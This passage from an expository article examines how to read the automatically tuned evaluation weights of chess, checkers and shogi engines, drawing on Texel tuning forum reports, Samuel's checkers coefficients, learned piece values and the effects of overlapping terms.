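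The middlegame bonus for a white king on b8 may be partly an extrapolation. A white king can seldom reach Black's back rank until most of the pieces have gone. If Texel blends its middlegame and endgame weights by phase, as Stockfish 12 does, the middlegame weight counts for little in such positions. Where it counts for a tenth, a bonus of 200 adds only 20, so a few late positions that needed a correction of +20 could produce a weight of +200. That weight would apply in full only in positions that almost never arise.

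The number of positions also overstates the evidence for a rare feature, because positions from the same game share one result. If a white king stood on b8 in only 20 games, for 15 positions in each, the tuner would have 300 positions but only 20 results. Österlund treated games, not positions, as the independent events, and thought he had more than enough games for all of Texel's weights. That may be true for common features, but he didn't report how many games had a white king on b8, so the bonus could be noise or a proxy for an opponent who can no longer attack.

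The pawn-race bonus is surprisingly small. With Texel's scaling, +157 in an otherwise even position predicts a result of 0.74, although a player who gets a queen unopposed should nearly always win. The code may sometimes detect a won race where there is none, or the bonuses for passed pawns may already cover most of the advantage. SlowChess, another engine tuned by reducing squared error, has a bonus of 610 for the same thing. Its programmer's account, *Automatic Tuning & Learning for Slow Chess Blitz Classic*, notes that the tuner made the value even larger. The two engines may use different units, but a fourfold gap suggests that the bonus depends heavily on how each program detects a race and what else it scores.

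### When a feature accompanies winning

Österlund illustrated his worry about correlation and causation by noting that ice cream sales and drownings rise together, but stopping the sales would not prevent drownings. He added that the method had worked for Texel anyway, possibly because "Correlation is not causation but it sure is a hint".

But that success came from the whole set of weights. To test a single weight, a programmer has to change it alone and check both the predictions and the play. In 2017, Koziol described doing roughly this with the chess engine Rodent in *cursed parameters in Texel tuning*. He changed weights by hand and kept a change if it improved the predictions over a million or two positions. Several of these changes made Rodent weaker in matches of 1,000 to 4,000 games. Other terms, such as a threat to give check with the queen, had always mattered in games but made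 no difference to the predictions.

Koziol suspected that these features occur too often for the losing side. For example, a losing player often looks for queen checks in the hope of forcing a draw. Threats of such checks would then be common in lost games, even if having one improves the player's chances in any given position. The two effects would cancel out, and the tuner would leave the weight unchanged.

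Jon Dart, who wrote the engine Arasan, thought Koziol had played too few games. If about 30% of games are drawn, the 95% margin of error is roughly ±18 Elo after 1,000 games and ±9 after 4,000. Koziol did not say how much weaker the engine played after each change, so some of his "cursed parameters" may have done badly in the test matches by chance. If the losses were real, they are the best evidence here for Österlund's worry, because the changes improved the predictions but made the engine weaker.

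A weight can also look like a preference when it is there to cancel another term. In the thread that Likens started, Ed Schröder recalled that his program favoured pushing its rook's pawn to a4, because the push gives the rook behind it two more squares and the mobility term rewarded that. To counter this, he made a pawn on a2 or a3 worth more than one on a4 or a5 during the opening. Anyone who read only the pawn table would see a preference against advancing the rook's pawn. The cause is known here because Schröder chose the values by hand and explained why.

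### Samuel's checkers coefficients

Arthur Samuel of IBM encountered unstable weights in 1959, in a checkers program that chose and weighted its own terms as it played. Its score combined the difference in pieces with 16 other terms from a list of 38. After each of its moves, the program compared its earlier score with the one its search now produced. For each term, it kept a running correlation between the term's sign and the direction of the change in score. If the correlation was negative, the program reversed the sign of the term's weight. If a term repeatedly had the lowest correlation, the program moved it to the bottom of a reserve list and replaced it with another.

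Samuel fixed the sign of the piece difference himself. With that sign reversed, the program would have played give-away checkers and learned to give pieces away more effectively. The fixed term also mattered because the program learned by matching its own later scores. Without that term, it could have matched them perfectly by keeping only terms that never change, such as the number of squares on the board.

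The learned weights were very unstable in the first 28 games. At least 20 different terms held the largest weight at some point, and two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed. In the first seven games, the top term changed at least 14 times. Someone who read the weights at two different times could have reached opposite conclusions about what the program favoured.

Samuel traced part of this to new terms that dominated the formula on too little evidence, so he had a new term enter every 32 moves instead of every eight. Bad moves by the opponent had also distorted the program's learning, so he made it change its weights less when its score rose than when it fell, much as KnightCap's developers did decades later. In a second series, many of the weights' initial signs had proved wrong after 13 or 14 games, and the weights began to settle after 31 or 32.

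These are five of the 12 leading terms after 42 games, during which the program made 1,039 sets of adjustments:

| Term | What it measures | Correlation | Weight | Times adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOC 2 | A combination of mobility and control of the centre | 0.45 | −2¹⁸ | 84 |
| KCENT | Kings in the centre | 0.40 | +2¹⁶ | 127 |
| ADV | Men on the fifth and sixth rows, minus men on the third and fourth | 0.19 | −2⁸ | 739 |
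| BACK | Holding two key back-row squares while the opponent has no kings | 0.14 | −2⁶ | 6 |
| MOC 3 | Another combination of mobility and control of the centre | 0.10 | +2⁴ | 89 |

The positive weight for kings in the centre fits ordinary checkers advice. The negative weight for ADV is less expected, since a man has to advance to become a king. The program adjusted this weight 739 times, so too few adjustments cannot be the explanation. Advanced men may themselves have been a weakness in these games, or they may have accompanied some other weakness, such as gaps behind them. Samuel did not test the term separately, so we cannot tell from his results which explanation is right.

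BACK is a much weaker case. Players usually hold those back-row squares to stop the opponent from getting kings, but the program penalised doing so. Noise is the best explanation, because the program had adjusted the weight only six times. A reader couldn't tell this from the weight without also seeing the number of adjustments.

The sizes of the weights are also misleading because they greatly exaggerate the evidence that one term matters more than another. In Samuel's table, the exponent is about 40 times the correlation, so a small difference in correlation becomes a large difference in weight. MOC 2 has 4.5 times the correlation of MOC 3 but 16,384 times the weight. The program did score positions with these weights, so MOC 2 could easily outweigh all the terms below it.

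Missing terms are no easier to interpret. The program discarded one mobility term after 707 adjustments and a term for control of the centre after 386, yet the term with the largest learned weight combined mobility and control of the centre. The program also dropped a second term for guarding the back row without ever having adjusted it, so that term's absence is no evidence about its value.

*Temporal Difference Learning Applied to a High-Performance Game-Playing Program* (Schaeffer, Hlynka and Jussila, 2001) later tested learned weights for the same game against those that Chinook's developers had tuned by hand over five years. The learned weights could compete with the hand-tuned ones, unlike those from the 1990 attempt at imitating experts. This is good evidence for the learning method, but it does not show whether the two sets of weights agreed about any particular term, because equally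 strong evaluation functions can weight terms differently.

### Weights from too few games

Some reports of odd weights include enough detail about the training data to suggest a cause. In 2023, Ciocoiu reported in *Issue with Texel Tuning* that his tuner, using about 670,000 positions from 9,000 games, had set the value of a queen on g3 to −555 centipawns. The tempo bonus, which normally rewards the side whose turn it is to move, had become −107. Andrew Grant, who wrote the engine Ethereal, diagnosed overfitting from a lack of data, meaning that the weights had matched accidental patterns in those games.

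Thomas Jahn, another engine author, explained how this could happen. If a queen stands on g3 in only a dozen positions and its side lost every one of those games, the tuner will penalize the square heavily. He also pointed out that all the games were against a stronger engine. The gap was about 300 Elo, so Ciocoiu's engine would be expected to score only about 15%. If Ciocoiu's engine often put its queen on g3 and its opponent rarely did, the penalty would be a proxy for playing strength, and more games against the same opponent would not remove it.

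Ciocoiu's formula may also have enlarged the numbers. His curve for turning scores into predicted results was 2.6 times flatter than Texel's, so it took a larger score to predict the same result. On Texel's curve, −555 corresponds to about −213, still an enormous penalty for a queen's square. Jahn advised checking the tuner on a proven set of positions first to separate the possible causes, and Ciocoiu planned to try the Zurichess positions.

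Dart had recommended another remedy to Koziol, called regularization, which adds a cost for large weights to the error. Take a simplified case in which n positions each call for a weight of a, and the tuner minimises

n(w − a)² + mw²

The resulting weight is w = na / (n + m), where n is the number of positions. With m = 1,000 and a = −555, a dozen positions give a weight of only about −7, while 50,000 give −544. A large weight therefore requires many positions. This helps with rare squares, but it would not remove a common proxy such as the poisoned pawn.

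Grant had struggled with odd weights himself in 2017, as Shawul and Grant discussed in *Troubles with Texel Tuning*. He started every weight in Ethereal at zero and tuned them all, and the result was about 30 Elo weaker than the existing version. These are some of the values for the number of moves available to a queen:

| Queen moves | Middlegame | Endgame |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −20 | −5 |
| 12 | 19 | 29 |
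| 21 | 48 | 73 |
| 24 | 29 | 46 |
| 27 | 3 | 6 |

In the table, a queen with 27 moves scores barely higher than one with none and much lower than one with 21. A forum member named Evert suspected that the training positions contained no queens with so many moves. The near-zero values for the highest move counts are consistent with this, since every weight began at zero and a tuner with almost no relevant data would barely change them. Evert suggested tuning a formula that generates the whole table, so that data on common move counts would help set the values for rare ones.

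Nobody showed that these entries caused the loss of strength. Evert had other complaints about the weights, including middlegame values for the rook and queen that he thought were far too low. Tuning could also improve Ethereal, and Grant's *Evaluation & Tuning in Chess Engines* reports gains of about 10.0, 3.4 and 2.3 Elo from three rounds with a better tuner in 2020. The old tuner had ignored that a later correction for a position's complexity could offset a change to an endgame weight, so some of the old endgame weights may have been wrong even where the data were plentiful.

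In the same 2017 thread, a programmer named D Sceviour reported that his tuner returned values anywhere from −500 to 500 for the weight on redundant rooks, a term that adjusts for two rooks partly doing the same work. Sceviour suspected a faulty formula and deleted the term. A number that varies this widely cannot represent a stable preference, and a programmer can detect the problem by running the tuner again.

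### Weights that follow the choice of positions

A weight can also be stable and still depend on which positions the programmer chose. In *Ethereal Tuning*, Buijs (2020) tuned the same engine on two sets of positions that Grant had released. The first set produced "very strange weights", with piece values that kept falling for the opening and rising for the endgame, while the second produced weights close to those from his own four million positions. Only the data had changed, so the strange values came from the first set, though Buijs did not know how the two sets differed.

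Other programmers had mixed results with the released positions. Fabian von der Warth's engine gained at least 40 Elo, while Dart's got weaker with the set that had given Buijs trouble. Christopher Whittington found that tuning on the positions shrank his carefully chosen weights for attacking the king to almost nothing, and he noticed a change in how his engine played. His original weights may have been too high, or the positions may have contained few of the kinds of attack his engine could win with. He gave no match results that could show which explanation was right.

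An engine's own playing style can distort the sample too. *Automatic Tuning & Learning for Slow Chess Blitz Classic* reports that the evaluation began to reward knights on the edge of the board. The programmer guessed that SlowChess usually kept its knights away from the edge unless they served a purpose there, such as attacking the king. The tuning data would therefore have included many edge knights that had helped to win and few that were merely out of play.

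The guess has some support. When he added more training games, the bonus for knights on certain edge squares fell somewhat but did not disappear, so it was at least partly a product of the sample. Another suspicious weight, for a knight that could move to an outpost, fell further. It had been almost as high as the weight for a knight already on one, but in a later version the middlegame values were 17 and 30 respectively.

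His filter may have slowed the correction. From decisive games, he kept only positions in which the evaluation already favoured the eventual winner by more than one pawn, because he wanted to exclude games that a stronger engine had won from a poor position. But the filter also removed positions in which SlowChess overrated a knight on the edge, scored itself as ahead and then lost, and the tuner needed those counterexamples to correct the error.

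SlowChess's programmer estimated from games between several versions that automatic tuning had added almost 200 Elo across them. He still doubted that the weights were close to ideal. For example, a king in the endgame gets +7 if it has seven moves but −2 if it has eight. He wondered whether a king with all eight moves is too far from anything useful, so that the penalty is really for distance. He also found it hard to tell which strange values were mistakes, since some might compensate for other terms.

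Filtering can even hide the importance of the strongest pieces. In *test positions for texel tuning*, the programmer of Zurichess, who posts as brtzsnr, tried removing positions in which one side was ahead by more than 1,000 centipawns. After tuning, queens and rooks counted as almost irrelevant to winning, because few of the remaining positions had a side winning with an extra queen.

Matthew Lai had a similar problem with Giraffe, and in his case it affected the engine's moves. When he trained it only on balanced positions, it gave pawns away for nothing in the opening. Strong players rarely fall far behind that early, so the training games contained few examples of how much a missing pawn matters. Lai began making a random legal move in each training position before using it, which produced many more unbalanced positions, and Giraffe became much stronger.

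## Piece values as the easiest case

Tuning recovers piece values most reliably of all the weights, provided the training data include enough positions with unequal material. Giraffe's training data at first had too few. Programmers can also check the tuned values against those chess players have long used, which are 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen.

Beal and Smith (1997) learned piece values without human advice, using temporal difference learning on five weights, one for each type of piece except the king. The values learned from about 2,000 games of self-play did at least as well as the traditional ones.

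*Temporal Difference Learning in Complex Domains* (Smith, 2000) reports a fuller set of runs, five of 10,000 games each. Every weight started at 1, so a queen and a pawn at first had the same value. The evaluation function scored only material, and the program chose at random among moves with the same score, which kept the games varied. The order of the piece values emerged within a few hundred games. In matches of 2,000 games against the same program with the traditional values, the five learned sets scored 58% or 59%, a lead of about 60 Elo.

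Those runs searched four moves ahead, counting each side's move separately. Smith also tried other depths. The table gives the average learned values in pawns, with the score against the traditional values at the same depth.

| Search depth | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen | Match score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional values | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 | – |
| 1 | 1.86 | 2.11 | 3.34 | 7.26 | 54% |
| 2 | 2.75 | 3.52 | 4.84 | 11.04 | 54% |
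| 3 | 1.75 | 2.31 | 3.88 | 8.08 | 60% |
| 4 | 2.72 | 3.38 | 4.97 | 11.49 | 59% |
| 5 | 2.14 | 2.49 | 4.06 | 8.11 | 63% |
| 6 | 2.91 | 3.49 | 5.08 | 10.68 | 62% |

The learned values won at every search depth, but they varied with depth. A queen is worth about 8 pawns at odd depths and 11 at even ones, a much larger difference than the variation between runs. Smith thinks this is probably because stopping the search after one side's move or the other's biases the scores for or against the player to move.

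Much of the disagreement comes from the pawn. Measured in rooks, the queen's value ranges only from 2.0 to 2.3. Dividing by the pawn's value makes the numbers easy to compare, but any distortion in the pawn's weight then distorts the value of every other piece.

The match results don't show which value for the queen is right. Muller (2008), in a forum comment on chess variants, estimated that a program valuing a queen at 7.5 pawns instead of 9.5 would make bad trades in only 10% to 20% of cases. The error does no harm when queens are traded for each other, and matters only in less common exchanges, such as a queen for a rook and a bishop. The learned values may also have done better partly because they distinguished bishops from knights. The traditional values for the two pieces are equal, so Smith's program would trade one for the other at random when using them.

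### Shogi, where experts avoid numbers

Shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, was a harder test because its experts prefer not to assign values to the pieces. A player who captures a piece can later return it to the board as their own. Most pieces can also promote, so Smith's program had 13 weights to learn, seven for ordinary pieces and six for promoted ones.

All five runs, of 6,000 games each, ranked the ordinary pieces in the same order: pawn, lance, knight, silver, gold, bishop, rook. The averaged values scored 62% against a set that a shogi beginner had chosen with the help of a book, 60% against a set based on the program Gnu Shogi, and 55% against the values from YSS, which had won the 1997 computer world championship. YSS's author had chosen those values for a program that also scored king safety and other positional features, so they may still have been right for YSS. The results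 show that self-play can find good piece values without an accepted human set to aim for.

### Piece values for a neural network

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, scores positions with a neural network that has no weight for a knight to look up. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) therefore fitted a much simpler evaluation function that only counts pieces. Its weights were 3.05 pawns for a knight, 3.33 for a bishop, 5.63 for a rook and 9.5 for a queen. These numbers summarise how material relates to results in AlphaZero's chess, and need not correspond to anything inside the network.

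The researchers mainly wanted piece values for new chess variants, to help people start playing them. They used ordinary chess as a check. The method produced familiar values there, so they concluded that its estimates for the variants were probably about right too.

A post on the chess site Lichess, *Finding the value of pieces*, applies a similar method to games by Fairy-Stockfish, an engine that plays many chess variants. The programmer took 100,000 positions, left out those that came straight after a capture or promotion, and used logistic regression to predict the result from the difference in material.

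| Piece | Chess | Crazyhouse | Atomic chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Knight | 3.16 | 1.73 | 1.53 |
| Bishop | 3.28 | 1.69 | 1.92 |
| Rook | 4.93 | 3.05 | 2.72 |
| Queen | 9.82 | 3.94 | 5.57 |
| King | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In crazyhouse, players can put captured pieces back on the board, as in shogi, and in atomic chess a capture destroys the pieces around it, except for pawns. The values change a great deal with the rules, so the method does more than reproduce the traditional scale.

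### Why these weights are readable

The king has a value of zero in that table because each side always has exactly one. The difference is therefore always zero, and the regression cannot estimate the king's value. Shannon, by contrast, gave the king a weight of 200. A piece value is readable only if the two sides often have different numbers of that piece, as they do with pawns, knights, bishops and rooks.

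Pieces also appear in every game, so their weights settle quickly. According to Don Beal in Chessprogramming Wiki's *Temporal Difference Learning*, the order of the piece values settles after around 500 games of self-play, while the values of pieces on particular squares take about 5,000 games.

Smith's shogi runs show what happens to rarer pieces in the same program. A promoted pawn, lance, knight or silver moves exactly like a gold. These are their average values in the program's own units, at two search depths:

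| Piece | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Promoted pawn | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Promoted lance | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Promoted knight | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Promoted silver | 0.23 | 0.77 |

Some differences make sense. An opponent who captures a promoted pawn gets only an ordinary pawn to put back on the board, so losing one does less harm than losing a promoted silver. But the promoted silver has the lowest value at depth 3, barely a third of an ordinary silver's, and the highest at depth 4. Smith suspected that promoted pieces were too rare for their values to settle in 6,000 games.

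Piece values are also large compared with most of the effects they might absorb from features the evaluation function leaves out. Suppose one such feature pushes another weight up by 30 centipawns. This would turn a doubled-pawn penalty of 20 into a bonus of 10, which would mislead a reader, but it would only raise a rook's value from 500 to 530.

Finally, the pawn provides a unit. Doubling every value in an evaluation function that only counts material leaves its choice of moves unchanged, so only the ratios matter. This is why KnightCap's developers held the pawn's value fixed. Measuring in pawns also makes the Zurichess values easier to compare. Removing drawn games lowered the endgame queen from 17.7 pawns to 13.0, a much smaller change than the change in the raw weights.

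### What one piece is worth in one position

A single value for each type of piece is an average over many positions. Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026), in *PAWN*, studied how far individual pieces depart from it. They defined the value of a piece x in a position P by ablation, which means removing something to see what changes:

v = E(P) − E(P without x)

E is Stockfish 17's score after a search to depth 20. One of the two datasets contains 12.3 million piece values from 533,540 positions in grandmasters' slow games from 2023. The other contains 11.7 million piece values from games played by the former world champion Magnus Carlsen, many of them fast.

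Averaging these values gives a value for each type of piece. The table compares this scale with the others, including one by Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has studied piece values statistically.

| Scale | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Kaufman, middlegame | 1 | 3.25 | 3.5 | 5 | 9.75 |
| AlphaZero, by regression | 1 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
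| Fairy-Stockfish, by regression | 1 | 3.16 | 3.28 | 4.93 | 9.82 |
| Stockfish 17, by removal | 1 | 3.29 | 3.54 | 3.77 | 5.14 |

The removal method gives familiar values for knights and bishops but a queen worth only 5.14 pawns. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because recent versions of Stockfish tie their scores to the chances of winning, drawing and losing. Once a player is losing badly, losing more material changes those chances very little. On Texel's curve, for example, a player 500 centipawns behind has an expected result of 0.037, and one 900 behind has 0.003, so removing a queen instead of a rook lowers the expected result by only another 0.034 of a point.

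The regressions avoid most of this problem because they add up the piece values before converting the total into a predicted result. Tang and colleagues did not test their explanation, but it fits the pattern, since only the two most valuable pieces come out far too low. The queen's value of 5.14 reflects the scale and is not evidence that Stockfish undervalues queens.

The researchers then trained networks to predict a piece's value without running Stockfish. The simplest ones received only the piece's type, colour and square. Others also received a summary of the whole board, which a second network had compressed into 512 numbers. These are the average errors of the best network of each kind, in centipawns, on games kept out of the training:

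| Games | Piece and square only | With the whole board | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters' slow games | 77.99 | 65.45 | 16% |
| Carlsen's games | 83.19 | 72.67 | 13% |

In two example positions, Black has a bishop on g7. White's pawns block its diagonal in the first, and it helps to attack a White pawn on c3 in the second. The simpler networks do not account for this difference and value both bishops at 539 centipawns, while the network that receives the whole board values the first at 453 and the second at 950.

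Context clearly matters, but the 16% doesn't measure how much. The board summary left out whose turn it was, and a better network might reduce the error further. On the other hand, 6% to 8% of the test positions also occurred in the training games, which may have made the results look better than they should. Removing a piece also changes the value of the others. In one opening position, White's a-pawn and h-pawn have low values partly because removing either one opens a file for the rook behind it.

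### When a piece's value depends on the others

A piece's value depends partly on which other pieces are on the board. Wikipedia's *Chess piece relative value* gives an extreme case where three queens lose badly to seven knights when both sides start behind a row of pawns, even though the traditional values total 27 for the queens and 21 for the knights. Ralph Betza, who studied chess variants, attributed such results to a "leveling effect", in which a queen has to avoid any square where a knight could take it, even if the other side would lose the knight in return, so many weaker pieces together keep the queens off much of the board.

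In normal games, a piece's value also depends on the other material on the board, though less strongly. Kaufman's *The Evaluation of Material Imbalances* estimated these effects from games between strong human players. He found that having both bishops is worth about half a pawn beyond the value of the two pieces. He also recommended raising a knight's value by 1/16 of a pawn for each pawn its side has above five, and lowering a rook's by 1/8, with the opposite changes below five. Pawns block the open files that rooks need, but knights can jump over them.

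| Own pawns | Knight | Rook | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.44 | 4.63 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 3.25 | 5.00 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 3.06 | 5.38 | 2.31 |

By this rule, winning a rook for a knight gains almost twice as much with two pawns left as with eight.

Stockfish's hand-written evaluation handled such effects with a polynomial. It gave each type of piece its own value. It also multiplied the numbers of two types together, such as a side's knights and its pawns, or its queens and the opponent's rooks, and gave each product a weight. It counted a pair of bishops as an extra type of piece.

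Kaufman's rule for knights has the same form. With N knights and P pawns, their total value is

3.25N + N(P − 5)/16 = 2.94N + 0.0625NP

The two sides of this equation always give the same score, but the coefficient of N is now 2.94, which is the value of a knight to a side with no pawns. Someone who read that coefficient as "the value of a knight" would underestimate a knight by half a pawn at the start of the game. Stockfish's polynomial contained many such products, so a reader had to fill in the number of each type of piece before working out what any one piece was worth.

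Its bonus for two bishops also need not match Kaufman's half pawn, because its mobility term rewarded some of the same advantages.

### The sign of the piece term

All these methods estimate how much a piece is worth, but something must also determine whether the program treats having more pieces as good. In his checkers program, Arthur Samuel fixed the sign of the piece term, which ruled out the give-away game, in which a player wins by losing every piece or having no legal move. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* calls the sign "one of the instructions to the machine defining its task". Samuel also set a king's value at one and a half ordinary men, so the program's willingness to trade three men for two kings reflected his judgement rather than anything it had learned.

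Texel tuning doesn't need the programmer to fix a sign, because the game results determine the signs of the weights. If a programmer swapped the win and loss labels in the training games, the best-fitting weights would have the same sizes but opposite signs. The programmer still defines the task through these labels.

Osman and Mańdziuk (2005), in *TD-GAC*, took this approach to give-away checkers. They used 22 simple terms based on Samuel's, but their program learned every weight, including the one for the difference in pieces, from whether it won under the give-away rules. With the best training method, the program scored about 75% against opponents with random weights and 57% against stronger ones they had trained earlier. The paper doesn't give the final weights, so it doesn't show whether the weight for pieces became negative.

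Giving pieces a negative value would not have been enough on its own. In *Evolution of heuristics for give-away checkers*, Kusiak, Walędzik and Mańdziuk (2005) note that losing pieces as fast as possible works badly, partly because a player's last piece has few moves and may be unable to get itself captured. They show two positions in which White has only one piece left and still loses. A player with a single king can also easily be forced to capture all of the opponent's pieces.

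Droste and Fürnkranz (2008) had a similar experience with suicide chess and two other variants. They describe the learned piece values as "in several ways surprising", though programs generally played better with them than with the values programmers had used before.

The best evidence about the weights themselves comes from *Evolutionary-based heuristic generators for checkers and give-away checkers* (Mańdziuk, Kusiak and Walędzik, 2007). The researchers evolved evaluation functions by keeping and recombining those that did best. In some tests of give-away checkers, they gave each side's pieces separate weights. If only the difference in material mattered, one more piece for a player would change the score by as much as one fewer for the opponent. Most terms evolved roughly opposite weights for the two sides, but the main exceptions were the numbers of men and kings.

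The researchers suspected that these weights were making up for a formula too simple for the game, since a player wants to lose pieces but also needs enough of them to force captures. Match results did not show a clear benefit from the separate weights. With the better of the two evolutionary methods, the version with separate weights scored 65% against Osman and Mańdziuk's program, and the version with differences scored 51%. Against an opponent that scored every unfinished position as a draw, they scored 65% and 80% respectively. With only 40 games in the first match and 20 in the second, either result could be chance.

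## Why different weights can produce the same play

Two engines can have different weights and still choose the same move in every position. Doubling every value in an engine that only counts material is the simplest example, but minimax allows much more than doubling. If g is any function that always rises when its input rises, then

max(g(a), g(b)) = g(max(a, b))

and the same is true of the minimum. Suppose an engine replaces every score s at the end of its search with g(s). The score it works out for each move is then g of the old one, so the best move is still the best.

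In the minimax example from the first section, Black could hold White to −40 after move A and +20 after move B. Texel's curve turns the four scores in that tree into expected results of 0.69 and 0.44 after A, and 0.55 and 0.53 after B. White still plays B, but the distances between the scores have changed. Going from level to 100 centipawns ahead adds 0.157 to the expected result, while going from 500 to 600 adds only 0.017.

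The function has to act on the total score and on any fixed scores the search uses, such as 0 for a draw by repetition. Applying it to each weight separately can change how the engine plays. For example, if a pawn is worth 1 and a knight 3, three pawns balance a knight. Squaring each weight makes the knight worth nine pawns, so the engine will make different trades.

### Order without distance

Gomboc, Buro and Marsland, in *Tuning evaluation functions by maximizing concordance*, conclude that chess scores rank positions but that the distances between scores are not meaningful. The paper develops the argument of Gomboc's 2004 thesis of the same title. Minimax depends only on which of two positions is better, not on how much better it is. A program could pass the positions themselves up the tree and compare them directly, without using numbers.

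Engines also use the distances between scores to save time. Futility pruning, for example, skips moves when the current score trails the best alternative by more than a set margin, because those moves seem unlikely to catch up. If a programmer doubled every weight but left the margin at 200, the engine would skip more moves and might play differently. Gomboc and colleagues reply that programmers set such margins by experiment anyway, and that distances are nearly meaningful between −200 and +200, where most of the important decisions fall. Texel's curve is roughly consistent with this, since the second pawn of advantage adds 0.129 to the expected result, compared with 0.157 for the first.

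They also tuned an engine using order alone. Their data came from *Chess Informant*, a series of books in which experts mark positions with one of seven symbols, from a decisive advantage for Black to a decisive advantage for White. They measured how well the engine's scores agreed with the experts by Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The researchers set 11 of the weights in Robert Hyatt's engine Crafty to 50, with the pawn fixed at 100, and adjusted them to raise τ. Before tuning, this version scored 2.4% over 400 games against the normal Crafty. After 300 rounds of tuning, it scored 51%. The knight and bishop weights had quickly climbed to about 285.

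The order of positions can reveal the ratios between weights, but not the scale of the scores. If a knight were worth only one pawn, the engine would put too many pairs of positions in the wrong order. Texel's tuner also fixes the scale, but only by convention. The Chessprogramming wiki quotes Peter Österlund calling K "just an arbitrary scaling constant". Halving K while doubling every weight would give the same predictions.

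Order is no longer enough when a program has to average over chance. In backgammon, a player who looks ahead must allow for 21 different rolls of the dice, so the program weights the score after each roll by its probability and adds them up. Weld (2016), in *Expecti-Max Search for Stochastic Games*, a set of lecture slides, gives a small example with two moves, each leading to two equally likely outcomes:

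| | First move | Second move | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of the outcomes | 0 and 40 | 20 and 30 | |
| Worst outcome | 0 | 20 | Second |
| Average | 20 | 25 | Second |
| Scores squared | 0 and 1,600 | 400 and 900 | |
| Worst outcome, squared scores | 0 | 400 | Second |
| Average, squared scores | 800 | 650 | First |

Squaring keeps the four outcomes in order, so a player who assumes the worst makes the same choice. A player who averages switches to the first move, because squaring stretches the gap between 30 and 40 more than the others. According to course notes from MIT, the only changes to a score s that always preserve an averaging player's choices are those of the form as + b, where a is positive. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number therefore doesn't affect play in backgammon either, but a nonlinear change to the scores can.

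### When two terms overlap

A common scale is easy to correct for, since a reader can divide everything by the value of a pawn. Overlapping terms are a harder problem. Suppose one term rewards a castled king and another rewards the pawns sheltering it, and in every training position a side has both or neither. These three pairs of weights then score all the training positions alike:

| The position has | Weights (30, 0) | Weights (0, 30) | Weights (80, −50) |
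|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Only the castled king | 30 | 0 | 80 |
| Only the pawn shelter | 0 | 30 | −50 |

The data determine only the sum of the two weights. Someone reading the third pair would conclude that the engine has learned a preference against sheltering its king, and someone reading the second would conclude that it has learned no preference about castling, but the games support neither conclusion.

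The pair the tuner returns depends on where it starts. Starting from (0, 0), Österlund's one-step-at-a-time routine would raise the two weights in turn and stop at (15, 15). Starting from (50, 0), where the sum is too high, it would lower them in turn and stop at (40, −10), which turns the second term into a penalty. Both pairs fit the games equally well. Regularization, which penalizes large weights, would select (15, 15) because that pair has the smallest sum of squares, but this would add no information about castling.

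Österlund's claim that terms no longer need to be independent is right for prediction, as long as the engine evaluates positions like those in the training games. But its search also reaches other positions, because it tries moves that no sensible player would make. When those moves push the pawns away from a castled king, the evaluations from the three pairs of weights differ by as much as 80 centipawns. The overlap between terms also makes a single weight just as hard to interpret as before.

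Real evaluation terms usually overlap only partly. If the king and shelter terms coincided in 9,980 of 10,000 positions, the tuner would have plenty of data for estimating the sum of their weights, but only the other 20 positions for estimating how to divide it between them. A few odd results among those 20 could move the two weights far in opposite directions.

Engine programmers run into this even with the most basic weights. In the forum thread *Tapered Evaluation and MSE (Texel Tuning)*, Desperado found that once the tuner could adjust the full evaluation, other terms made up for much of the pawn's value. The predictions improved, but Desperado thought the tuner had put part of that value on the "wrong" terms.

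In a second experiment, Gomboc and colleagues started from Crafty's normal weights instead of 50. The factor that scales king safety rose from 100 to almost 400, and the factor that makes the program treat the two kings differently fell from −40 to below −100. According to the researchers, the two factors together make the program guard its own king and ignore the opponent's. Someone who saw only the first factor might expect the program to attack the opponent's king as strongly as it defends its own.

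The program got worse, so these two weights did not cancel out completely. It scored 52.5% against the normal Crafty after 50 rounds of tuning and 34% after 125, although τ was still rising. Each match had only 60 games, which gives a margin of error of about nine percentage points, but chance is unlikely to explain a score of 34%. When the researchers held the two factors fixed and tuned the other nine weights, they found no significant difference in strength.

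They traced the problem to the sample, which had four times as many positions marked as decisive for White as positions marked slightly better for Black. The tuner could raise τ by fitting the common categories better and the rare ones worse. When the sample had equal numbers from each category, the two weights no longer drifted together. The same two terms can therefore be easy or hard to tell apart, depending on the positions in the training data.

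### Accurate predictions and good moves

The drop in Crafty's results while τ was rising is one example of a general problem, which is that a better fit need not lead to better moves. Tesauro (1992), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, illustrates it with two imaginary networks choosing between two moves in a game:

| Chance of winning | After move A | After move B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
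| True chance | 0.846 | 0.840 | A |
| Network 1's estimate | 0.842 | 0.843 | B |
| Network 2's estimate | 0.719 | 0.621 | A |

Network 1's errors are at most 0.004, but it scores B higher and so selects the worse move. Network 2 selects the better move despite errors of 0.127 and 0.219. Its average squared error, which is the quantity Texel's tuner minimises, is about 2,500 times that of Network 1.

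To choose the better of two moves, a network only has to get the sign of the difference between their values right. Errors that shift every candidate move by a similar amount cancel out, as TD-Gammon's errors often did. Tesauro, who developed TD-Gammon, expected this cancellation to matter most in games where the best move is often only slightly better than the next.

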